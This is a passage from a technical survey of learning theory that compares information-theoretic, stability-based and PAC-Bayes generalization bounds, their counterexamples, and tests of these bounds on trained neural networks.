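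$$\Lambda R\sqrt{\frac{2I(S;W)}n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Lambda R\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathrm{CMI}}n}.$$

To match the stability rate, the information would have to stay bounded as $n$ grows.

One counterexample works like the birthday problem. There are $d=2n^2$ perpendicular directions, and each example $z$ is a unit vector along one of them, chosen at random. The loss is $-\langle w,z\rangle$. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes $n^2$ steps, each adding $1/n^{3/2}$ times the average training example. If no two examples share a direction, the final $w$ has the entry $1/\sqrt n$ in each of the $n$ training directions and zero elsewhere.

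For $n=10{,}000$, the loss is $-0.01$ on every training example and almost exactly zero on new data, so the gap is 0.01. Swapping one training example moves the output by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$, so $\gamma$ is at most about 0.014.

In the CMI setting, an observer sees a pool of 20,000 examples, arranged in 10,000 pairs with one member of each used for training. With 200 million directions, we expect only about one case of two examples in the pool sharing a direction. For almost every pair, the observer can therefore see which member's direction has a non-zero entry. CMI is close to its maximum of $n\log2$, and the bound on the gap is 2.35, although the gap cannot exceed 2.

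The refinements of CMI fail as well. The losses alone reveal the training examples, because they are $-0.01$ on the training member of a pair and usually zero on the other. An observer who knows only one pair can identify its training member almost as reliably. An observer who knows no examples still learns $\log(2n)\approx9.9$ nats about each training example from the output. All these bounds fail because they allow for the revealed information to change the loss by its full range, but here it changes the loss by 0.01.

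### Why added noise does not help

Heavy noise would rescue the bound in this problem, because even the zero vector has a training loss within 0.01 of the output's. Haghifam and colleagues therefore constructed a second problem in which noise is expensive. Each example is a list of $d=\tfrac32n^22^n$ fair coin flips $z_j\in\{0,1\}$, and the loss is

$$\sum_jz_jw_j^2+\lambda\langle w,z\rangle+\max\{0,w_1,\dots,w_d\},$$

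where $\lambda$ is tiny. With $n=100$, about 15,000 coordinates are zero in every training example. On these coordinates the training loss has no quadratic term to pull $w_j$ back to zero, so the maximum term pushes each of them down by one step of 0.00045, where it stays. The other coordinates remain much closer to zero.

The output therefore lists the coordinates on which every training example is 0. A held-out example has a 1 on about half of these coordinates, so an observer can immediately tell that it was not in the training set.

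To hide the list, the noise would have to be comparable to 0.00045 in each coordinate. But the expected loss contains the term $\lVert w\rVert^2/2$, which limits the total length of the noise. Noise of total length 1, spread over about $2\times10^{34}$ coordinates, is about $7\times10^{-18}$ in each. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, no noise level brings the whole bound below a fixed positive constant, even if the analyst chooses the level knowing the data distribution. The true gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$. PAC-Bayes bounds that add Gaussian noise also fail on this construction.

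Their theorem measures the effect of noise by the absolute changes in training loss and expected loss. If these changes could cancel, unlimited noise would make the bound circular, as an unrestricted shift does in the bound of Peng and colleagues.

### Accurate learners must reveal their data

Haghifam and colleagues' counterexamples concern gradient descent. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves a limitation for every algorithm. If an algorithm reaches an expected excess risk of $r$ with $n$ examples under every distribution, then under some distribution

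$$I(S;W)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)\gtrsim\frac d{r^5n^6},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. At the best general rate, $r$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the basic information bound is then at least of order $\sqrt d/n^{9/4}$. With 100 examples, it becomes useless at about a billion parameters.

Livni's problem is otherwise easy. Each coordinate of $z$ is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with an unknown bias, and the loss is $\lVert w-z\rVert^2$. The sample average has excess risk at most $1/n$ in any dimension, and uniform convergence bounds the generalization gap by order $1/\sqrt n$.

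Livni's proof builds on attacks from the privacy literature, which can work on an output as simple as the sample average. Suppose $n=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and the coordinates happen to be unbiased. The inner product of the average with a training example is about 0.01, because that example makes up a hundredth of the average. With a new example it is about 0. Both values fluctuate by only about 0.0001, so an observer can recognise every training example. An algorithm that always returned zero would reveal nothing, but it would fail when the coordinates are biased.

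The theorem still applies when noise is added to an algorithm, because the noisy version is also an algorithm and must either reveal this much information or have a larger excess risk. The dimension-free information bounds for Langevin dynamics are consistent with this, since in high dimensions the noise they require prevents a low training loss.

Attias and co-workers proved a similar result for CMI in 2024. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) restates it for the loss $-\Lambda\langle w,z\rangle$, with $d$ at least of order $n^4\log n$. For any algorithm with excess risk $r$, some distribution makes CMI at least of order $(\Lambda R/r)^2$. The best algorithms need on the order of $(\Lambda R/r)^2$ examples to reach excess risk $r$, so their CMI grows in proportion to $n$ and the CMI bound never falls below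 a constant multiple of $\Lambda R$.

Attias and co-workers also turned this into a test for memorisation, which shows that an accurate learner in these problems has to memorise a substantial part of its data. An adversary receives the trained model, one candidate example and the data distribution, and guesses whether the candidate was in the training set. At the smallest sample size that allows excess risk $r$, the adversary correctly identifies on the order of $1/r^2$ training examples with probability at least 1/3. The probability that it mistakes even one held-out example for a training example can be made arbitrarily small by taking $d$ large enough.

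### Bringing stability into the information bound

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, attribute the problem to the fixed range of the loss. They instead apply the decoupling argument to the difference between two neighbouring models' losses, which is small for a stable algorithm.

One of their definitions takes the models trained on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ and finds the largest difference between their losses at any point that could have been the swapped example. Let $\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}}$ be the average of this largest difference over the data and the algorithm's random numbers. The term "sample-conditioned" reflects the fact that only models the algorithm can produce from real samples count. An observer then sees both models and one example that only one of them trained on, and has to say which. If the example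 gives the observer at most $J$ nats about the answer, whichever two models they are, the expected gap is at most

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}}\sqrt{2J}\le1.18\,\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}},$$

because $J$ cannot exceed $\log2$.

This works for both convex problems with linear losses. In the birthday problem, $\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}}$ is at most 0.014, so the bound is at most 0.017. In the problem with $\pm1$ examples, a swap rarely changes the majority, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}}$ is 0.008 even though $\gamma$ is 2. The bound is 0.0094, and the true gap is 0.0080.

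However, $\gamma_{\mathrm{sc}}$ already bounds the expected gap by the replace-one identity, without any information term. The factor $\sqrt{2J}$ tightens this bound only if $J$ is below half a nat. Wang and Mao acknowledge that in the birthday problem the information does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound improves with $n$ only because of stability.

They also state a version that multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt{2I(W;Z_i)}$, averaged over the examples, but it does not hold in general. When the model is the average of 10,000 numbers drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and the loss is squared error, this version would limit the gap to 0.000002, but the true gap is 0.000017. The proof fails because the neighbouring model can still depend on $Z_i$ once $W$ is known.

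### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Sefidgaran and colleagues keep CMI but apply it to a substitute for the trained model. They project $W$ onto a few random directions, add noise or round the result, and map it back to the original space. The substitute is built from far fewer numbers, so it carries less information about the training set. Their bound also includes the difference between the expected generalization gaps of the original and the substitute.

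For the loss $-\Lambda\langle w,z\rangle$, the gap is linear in $w$, and a suitably scaled random projection of $w$ equals $w$ on average, so the substitute for $w$ has nearly the same expected gap. Projecting onto a single random direction is enough, and gives the bound $8\Lambda R/\sqrt n$ for every algorithm, distribution and dimension. The bound also applies to Livni's problem, because the terms $\lVert w\rVert^2$ and $\lVert z\rVert^2$ do not affect the expected gap.

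A simpler argument gives a smaller bound for the same losses. The gap is at most $\Lambda R$ times the distance between the sample average and the true mean, and that distance is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in expectation. The projection method is more useful where no such argument is available. Sefidgaran and colleagues extend it to some non-convex losses, at the slower rate of $n^{-1/4}$.

They also conclude that good generalization does not require memorisation, because an adversary cannot reliably trace the training data from a suitable substitute. This is consistent with the theorem of Attias and co-workers, which is about learners with low excess risk. The substitute has the same gap as the original but not necessarily the same loss, and it can lie far outside the ball of permitted hypotheses. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data has no gap and memorises nothing.

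The 2026 bound of Peng and colleagues replaces the learner's output with its average given all the examples but one. For gradient descent, the bound recovers the stability rate up to a factor of two. Peng and colleagues also recover a stability-based rate of $1/n$ for SGD on smooth convex losses. They interpret this as showing that accurate learners, which reveal a lot about their training data, lie close to learners that reveal little. But computing the nearby learner requires knowing the data distribution, and the bound no longer contains an information term.

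The table compares the bounds for the birthday problem with 10,000 examples, ignoring the rare shared directions.

| Method | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| CMI | 2.35 |
| Uniform stability | 0.014 |
| Sample-conditioned stability with information | 0.017 |
| Projection and quantization | 0.08 |
| Output shifted to its average given the other examples | 0.02 |
| True gap | 0.01 |

### Definitions that make the same classes learnable

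The separations so far concern individual algorithms, but Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, compare definitions by which classes of two-label classifiers have a stable learner. They consider only distributions on which some classifier in the class makes no errors, and require the learner's expected error to tend to zero at a rate that holds for all of these distributions. Two definitions are weakly equivalent if every class with a learner stable under either definition also has a learner, possibly a different one, stable under the other.

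Moran and colleagues collect results by several groups which show that the following requirements are weakly equivalent:

- approximate differential privacy;
- $I(S;W)$ growing more slowly than $n$, with one limit for all distributions;
- for each data distribution, a prior from which the output's KL divergence grows more slowly than $n$, with probability tending to 1;
- global stability, which means that for each distribution the algorithm returns one particular hypothesis with at least some fixed probability.

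A class has such a learner if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner that predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction.

Their own theorem requires a single prior to work for every data distribution. This stricter version of KL stability is weakly equivalent to pure differential privacy, which has no additive constant. Part of the proof uses an algorithm that draws hypotheses from the prior until one fits all the training data. If a random hypothesis fits with probability at least $1/q$, the algorithm makes no hypothesis more than $q$ times as likely as under the prior, so the divergence is at most $\log q$. For a class with a pure differentially private learner, some prior makes $q$ grow only polynomially in $n$. With $q=n^3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the divergence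 is at most 28 nats and the expected gap at most 0.037.

Weak equivalence does not contradict the earlier separations. Choosing the better of two classifiers by training error is not differentially private, but a Gibbs algorithm can choose between them privately.

Uniform stability does not belong to this group, even in the weak sense. For thresholds on the real line, the earlier method of training on a random subset of $\sqrt n$ examples gives a learner whose expected error tends to zero. Its $\gamma$, for the loss averaged over the random choice of subset, also tends to zero. But thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner for them has $I(S;W)$ growing more slowly than $n$ under every distribution.

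## What the bounds say about trained neural networks

### The random-label test

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and co-authors replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. Networks trained on these labels still reached zero training error. No network can predict random labels for new images better than chance, so with ten classes the test error was about 90%, and so was the generalization gap. When trained on the true labels, one of these networks, a small version of the Inception architecture, also reached zero training error, but its test error was only 14%.

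Uniform stability cannot explain the difference, because $\gamma$ is a maximum over all neighbouring training sets, whatever their labels, and so has the same value in both experiments. The expected gap is at most $\gamma$, so the random-label experiment implies that $\gamma$ is at least 0.9, even when the error rate is averaged over the random numbers in SGD. The bound for the true labels is therefore also at least 0.9, although the measured gap is 0.14.

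A limit on $I(S;W)$ that holds for every data distribution fails in the same way. By the basic information bound, a gap of 0.9 with 50,000 examples requires $I(S;W)$ to be at least 81,000 nats, so the limit must be at least that large for the true labels too.

### Measures that depend on the data

Stability need not be measured in the worst case. Mutual information depends on the data distribution, so it can be small for true labels and large for random ones. One version measures how much information a model's losses on a pair of examples give about which one was used for training and which was held out. If the network makes no errors on its training data, this information is at least 0.62 nats per pair with random labels, but can be as low as 0.10 nats with true ones. The corresponding bounds on the test error rate are 90% and 14%.

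This separates the two cases, but it nearly restates the test error, because almost all of the information comes from mistakes on held-out examples. On-average replace-one stability has the same problem, since it equals the size of the expected gap. A stability measure helps explain generalization only if we can bound it without knowing how the model performs on new data.

Researchers have to check three things when they test a bound on trained networks: whether it is below its trivial value (100% for an error rate), whether it ranks models correctly, and whether they can compute it without fresh data. A bound can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

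### Bounds below the trivial value

In 2019, Negrea and co-authors tightened the bounds for SGLD by measuring how much gradients differ. Two years later, Harutyunyan and co-authors estimated the information in the predictions of a convolutional network trained to distinguish 4s from 9s in MNIST and a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Their bounds were below the trivial value, but the method needs a labelled pool twice the size of the training set and many training runs on different halves of it.

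Maurer and colleagues compared true and random labels. They used SGLD to train a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units on 8,000 examples. The tasks were to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, and animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. At $\beta=64{,}000$ the training error on random labels was about 10% or less. Their calibrated bound stayed at 50% or more for random labels and was close to the test error for true labels.

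A PAC-Bayes bound allows a true error of 50% at a training error of 10% only if the divergence from the prior is at least 0.37 nats per example. If training on true labels required the same divergence, the bound on the true error would be 31% even at zero training error. The divergence can be smaller for true labels because their training loss falls faster as $\beta$ rises.

The bounds were much looser on the full ten-class MNIST task, which has 60,000 training examples. A fully connected network had a training error of 1.2%, a test error of 3.4% and a bound on the test error of 24.7%. For a convolutional network, the figures were 0.3%, 1.8% and 20.3%. The bounds therefore allow gaps of 23.5 and 19.9 percentage points, more than ten times the measured gaps of 2.2 and 1.5.

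### Proving stability during training

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* instead bounds how far a particular training run could change. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, gives each weight an interval that contains the weight's value for every training set differing from $S$ in at most $k$ examples. For example, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and an input lies between $-1$ and 3, their product lies between $-2$ and 6. Applying such rules to every operation in every training step gives intervals for the final weights. Passing a test example through the network then gives an interval for its loss, whose width limits how much the loss can change.

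These certificates are most useful near the observed training set, but the expected gap is an average over all training sets. Let $\gamma(S)$ be the largest change in loss that replacing one example of $S$ can cause, either at the worst test point or on average over fresh ones. The paper extends it to other training sets by defining

$$B(S)=\sup_{S'}\gamma(S')\,e^{-\omega d(S,S')},$$

where $d(S,S')$ counts the examples in which the two sets differ and $\omega>0$ sets how quickly distant sets lose weight. Swapping one example changes $\log B$ by at most $\omega$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$,

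$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\le B(S)\exp\left(\omega\sqrt{\frac n2\log\frac1\delta}+\frac{n\omega^2}8\right).$$

With $\omega=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exponential factor is 3.9 at every sample size.

This bound can in principle differ between true and random labels. Randomising the labels of 500 two-class examples changes about 250 of them. At $\omega=1/\sqrt{500}$, the resulting training set has a weight of about 1/70,000 in $B(S)$, so instability there has little effect on the bound.

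The experiments certified small networks with 16 hidden units in each layer, trained on 500 examples. One network classified MNIST digits as odd or even using 50 numbers extracted from each image. Others separated animals from other objects using the features of a fixed ResNet-18, or identified hate speech in tweets using the embeddings of a language model such as Gemma-4-E2B. The method certified only the small classifier, not the large model that produced the features. Gradient clipping also helped keep the intervals finite. With a step size of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1, no weight can move by more than 0.5 in 100 steps, even if every training example changes.

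The certified bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the analysis of Hardt et al. with proven constants. Using numerical estimates of the constants instead gives values similar in size to the certified bounds, but without a guarantee. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, a bound by Kuzborskij and Lampert with estimated constants repeatedly fell below the true generalization gap.

The certified guarantee applies to the generalization gap averaged over training sets, not to the gap of any particular trained model. A guarantee for a single model uses a cruder certificate, which allows every training example to change, and multiplies it by about 56 at $n=500$ and $\delta=0.05$.

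### Ranking models

A bound far above the true gap could still help choose between models if it rose and fell with the gap. The full MNIST results include a clear case where a bound fails to do this. Maurer and colleagues compared their networks with those of Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors (2021), who trained networks with random weights to minimise four objectives based on PAC-Bayes bounds. Their bounds are proven and need only training data.

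| Training method | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective "quad" | 9.2% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Objective "lambda" | 7.3% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Objective "classic" | 14.1% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| Objective "bbb" | 2.9% | 55.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| SGLD with calibrated bound | 3.4% | 24.7% | 1.8% | 20.3% |

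For both architectures, the objective with the lowest test error has the highest bound. Choosing the network with the lowest proven bound would have meant picking "quad", whose test error is more than three times that of "bbb". The calibrated bounds correctly rank the convolutional network ahead of the fully connected one, but a comparison of two networks is little evidence that the bounds rank networks reliably.

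In certified training, each additional layer widens the intervals, so the bound rises with depth even if the true generalization gap does not. According to the paper, an improvement in the bound may reflect tighter intervals rather than better generalization.

Peng and colleagues tested more broadly whether their flatness-based bound for SGD ranks training settings by generalization gap. At each setting, they trained six ResNet-18 networks on different random splits of the CIFAR-10 training data and measured the gap in cross-entropy loss, capping the loss so that the theory applies. The bound followed the gap across changes in batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay, and exceeded it by only a few percent. Because it followed the gap as label noise changed, the bound passes a partial version of the random-label test.

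This agreement came almost entirely from the penalty for shifting the weights. The information term was close to zero, and its factor for the spread of the trained weights still moved in the wrong direction when the learning rate changed.

Gradient norms can also rank models. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate data by learning to remove noise from it. The training loss is the squared error in estimating the noise, so the generalization gap has its usual meaning. They applied a bound by Mou and co-authors for SGLD. With a constant step size $\eta$, $T$ steps and no weight penalty, its main term is, up to a constant,

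$$\sigma\sqrt{2T}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\eta\beta\,\overline{\lVert g\rVert^2}}n},$$

where $\overline{\lVert g\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of the gradients and the loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian.

Dupuis and colleagues compared the second square root with the measured gap for 8,192 examples from a mixture of nine Gaussians in four dimensions. The two correlated well, especially at high $\beta$, but the square root was larger than the gap. The bound also includes the factor $\sigma\sqrt{2T}$, which is $141\sigma$ for 10,000 steps. Leaving out this factor does not affect the ranking of runs of equal length, but agreement in ranking then does not test the size of the bound.

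Further experiments used image models trained with Adam, which adds no Gaussian noise and so falls outside the theorem. As a heuristic, these experiments replaced $\beta$ with the batch size divided by the step size and averaged the gradients over the last 200 steps. The resulting value correlated strongly with the generalization gap on photographs of butterflies and flowers, and on MNIST for most settings. The correlation was related to the training loss and seemed more relevant near convergence, so it may partly reflect how far each run had progressed.

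The total length of the shortest tree connecting the weights visited late in training correlated similarly with the generalization gap. The theorem behind this measure also contains a mutual-information term, which the experiments omitted because it is hard to estimate.

### The need for fresh data

Peng and colleagues say the major limitation of their bound is that it relies on gradients from held-out data, which prevents a training procedure from certifying its own result.

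The certified bounds also use a validation set when they average over test points. Let $M$ be the certified range of the loss. With 1,000 validation examples, certificates at 100 values of $k$ and a failure probability of 5%, the correction for sampling error is at least $0.019M$. The exponential factor raises it to $0.075M$, before counting any instability. If the same 1,000 examples were used as ordinary test data, Hoeffding's inequality would give, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the trained model's expected loss only $0.039M$ above its measured average. The certificate is therefore useful mainly for showing that the training procedure is stable.

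The remaining methods use only training data, but each has a drawback. Calibrated Gibbs bounds are unproven, and gradient norms rank models but don't give a useful bound. The bounds of Pérez-Ortiz et al. are proven and below the trivial value, but they require a special training objective and rank the resulting networks poorly.

### Whether stability explains generalization

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that bounds on the generalization gap only partly explain why learning succeeds. A model performs well on new data if its training loss is low and its gap is small. Stability can account for the small gap, but it doesn't explain why a stable algorithm can fit the labels of a real problem.

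The argument starts from a No Free Lunch theorem, which rests on simple counting. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, and each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly $19^{15}$ of them, so any prediction at 0 is correct for one in 19 of them.

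Both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taken modulo 19, fit the data, but the first gives 0 at 0 and the second gives 9. Most people would guess the first. Each formula belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound that depends only on class size is the same for both. Experience with earlier problems does not settle the choice, because predicting what the next problem will be like is another learning problem, and the same counting applies to it.

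Ebtekar and colleagues note that the definition of uniform stability also favours no particular kind of hypothesis. For example, in two-class problems, a stable algorithm can be turned into a second one using any fixed rule that marks some inputs. The second algorithm flips the training labels at marked inputs, runs the first algorithm, then flips its predictions at marked inputs. The flips do not change whether a prediction matches its label, and neighbouring training sets remain neighbours, so the second algorithm has the same $\gamma$. But if the marks are random, the flips make ordinary labels effectively random before the first algorithm is trained on them. If $\gamma$ is small, the second algorithm therefore cannot fit ordinary labels.

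The Gibbs experiments also show that stability limits the gap but not the training error, which depends on the labels. With 8,000 examples, a training loss between 0 and 1 and $\beta=500$, the stability of the Gibbs algorithm limits the expected gap between training and true error to $\beta/(2n)\approx0.031$ for any labels. On random labels the true error is 0.5, so the training error must average at least 0.47. On the true MNIST labels, Maurer and colleagues measured a training error of 0.17. If SGLD sampled exactly from the Gibbs distribution, the expected error on new digits would be about 0.20 or less.

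This supports Ebtekar and colleagues' account of what stability leaves unexplained, but it does not weaken the bound as a guarantee. Someone who has trained the model can observe the 0.17 and doesn't need to know why it is low. The guarantee is also compatible with the No Free Lunch theorem, because a stable algorithm has a high training error on most possible labellings. We need an explanation to predict, before training, which problems a network will learn.

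At $\beta=64{,}000$ the same formula gives 4, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. The calibrated bound uses training losses at higher temperatures, so it also depends on the unexplained fact that noisy training fits real labels easily.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that the missing part is a preference for short programs. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. They give the programs access to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor's total logarithmic loss can be lower than Solomonoff induction's by at most the amount of additional information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, so it serves as a standard of comparison.

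The evidence that neural networks resemble it is preliminary. One piece of evidence is a proof by Buzaglo and co-authors (2024) that wide networks with random weights compute the functions of much narrower networks disproportionately often. The Gibbs measurements are consistent with such a preference, since a training loss that falls quickly as $\beta$ rises means the prior gives substantial weight to networks that fit the data well. But the measurements do not show that the prior favours those networks because they correspond to short programs.
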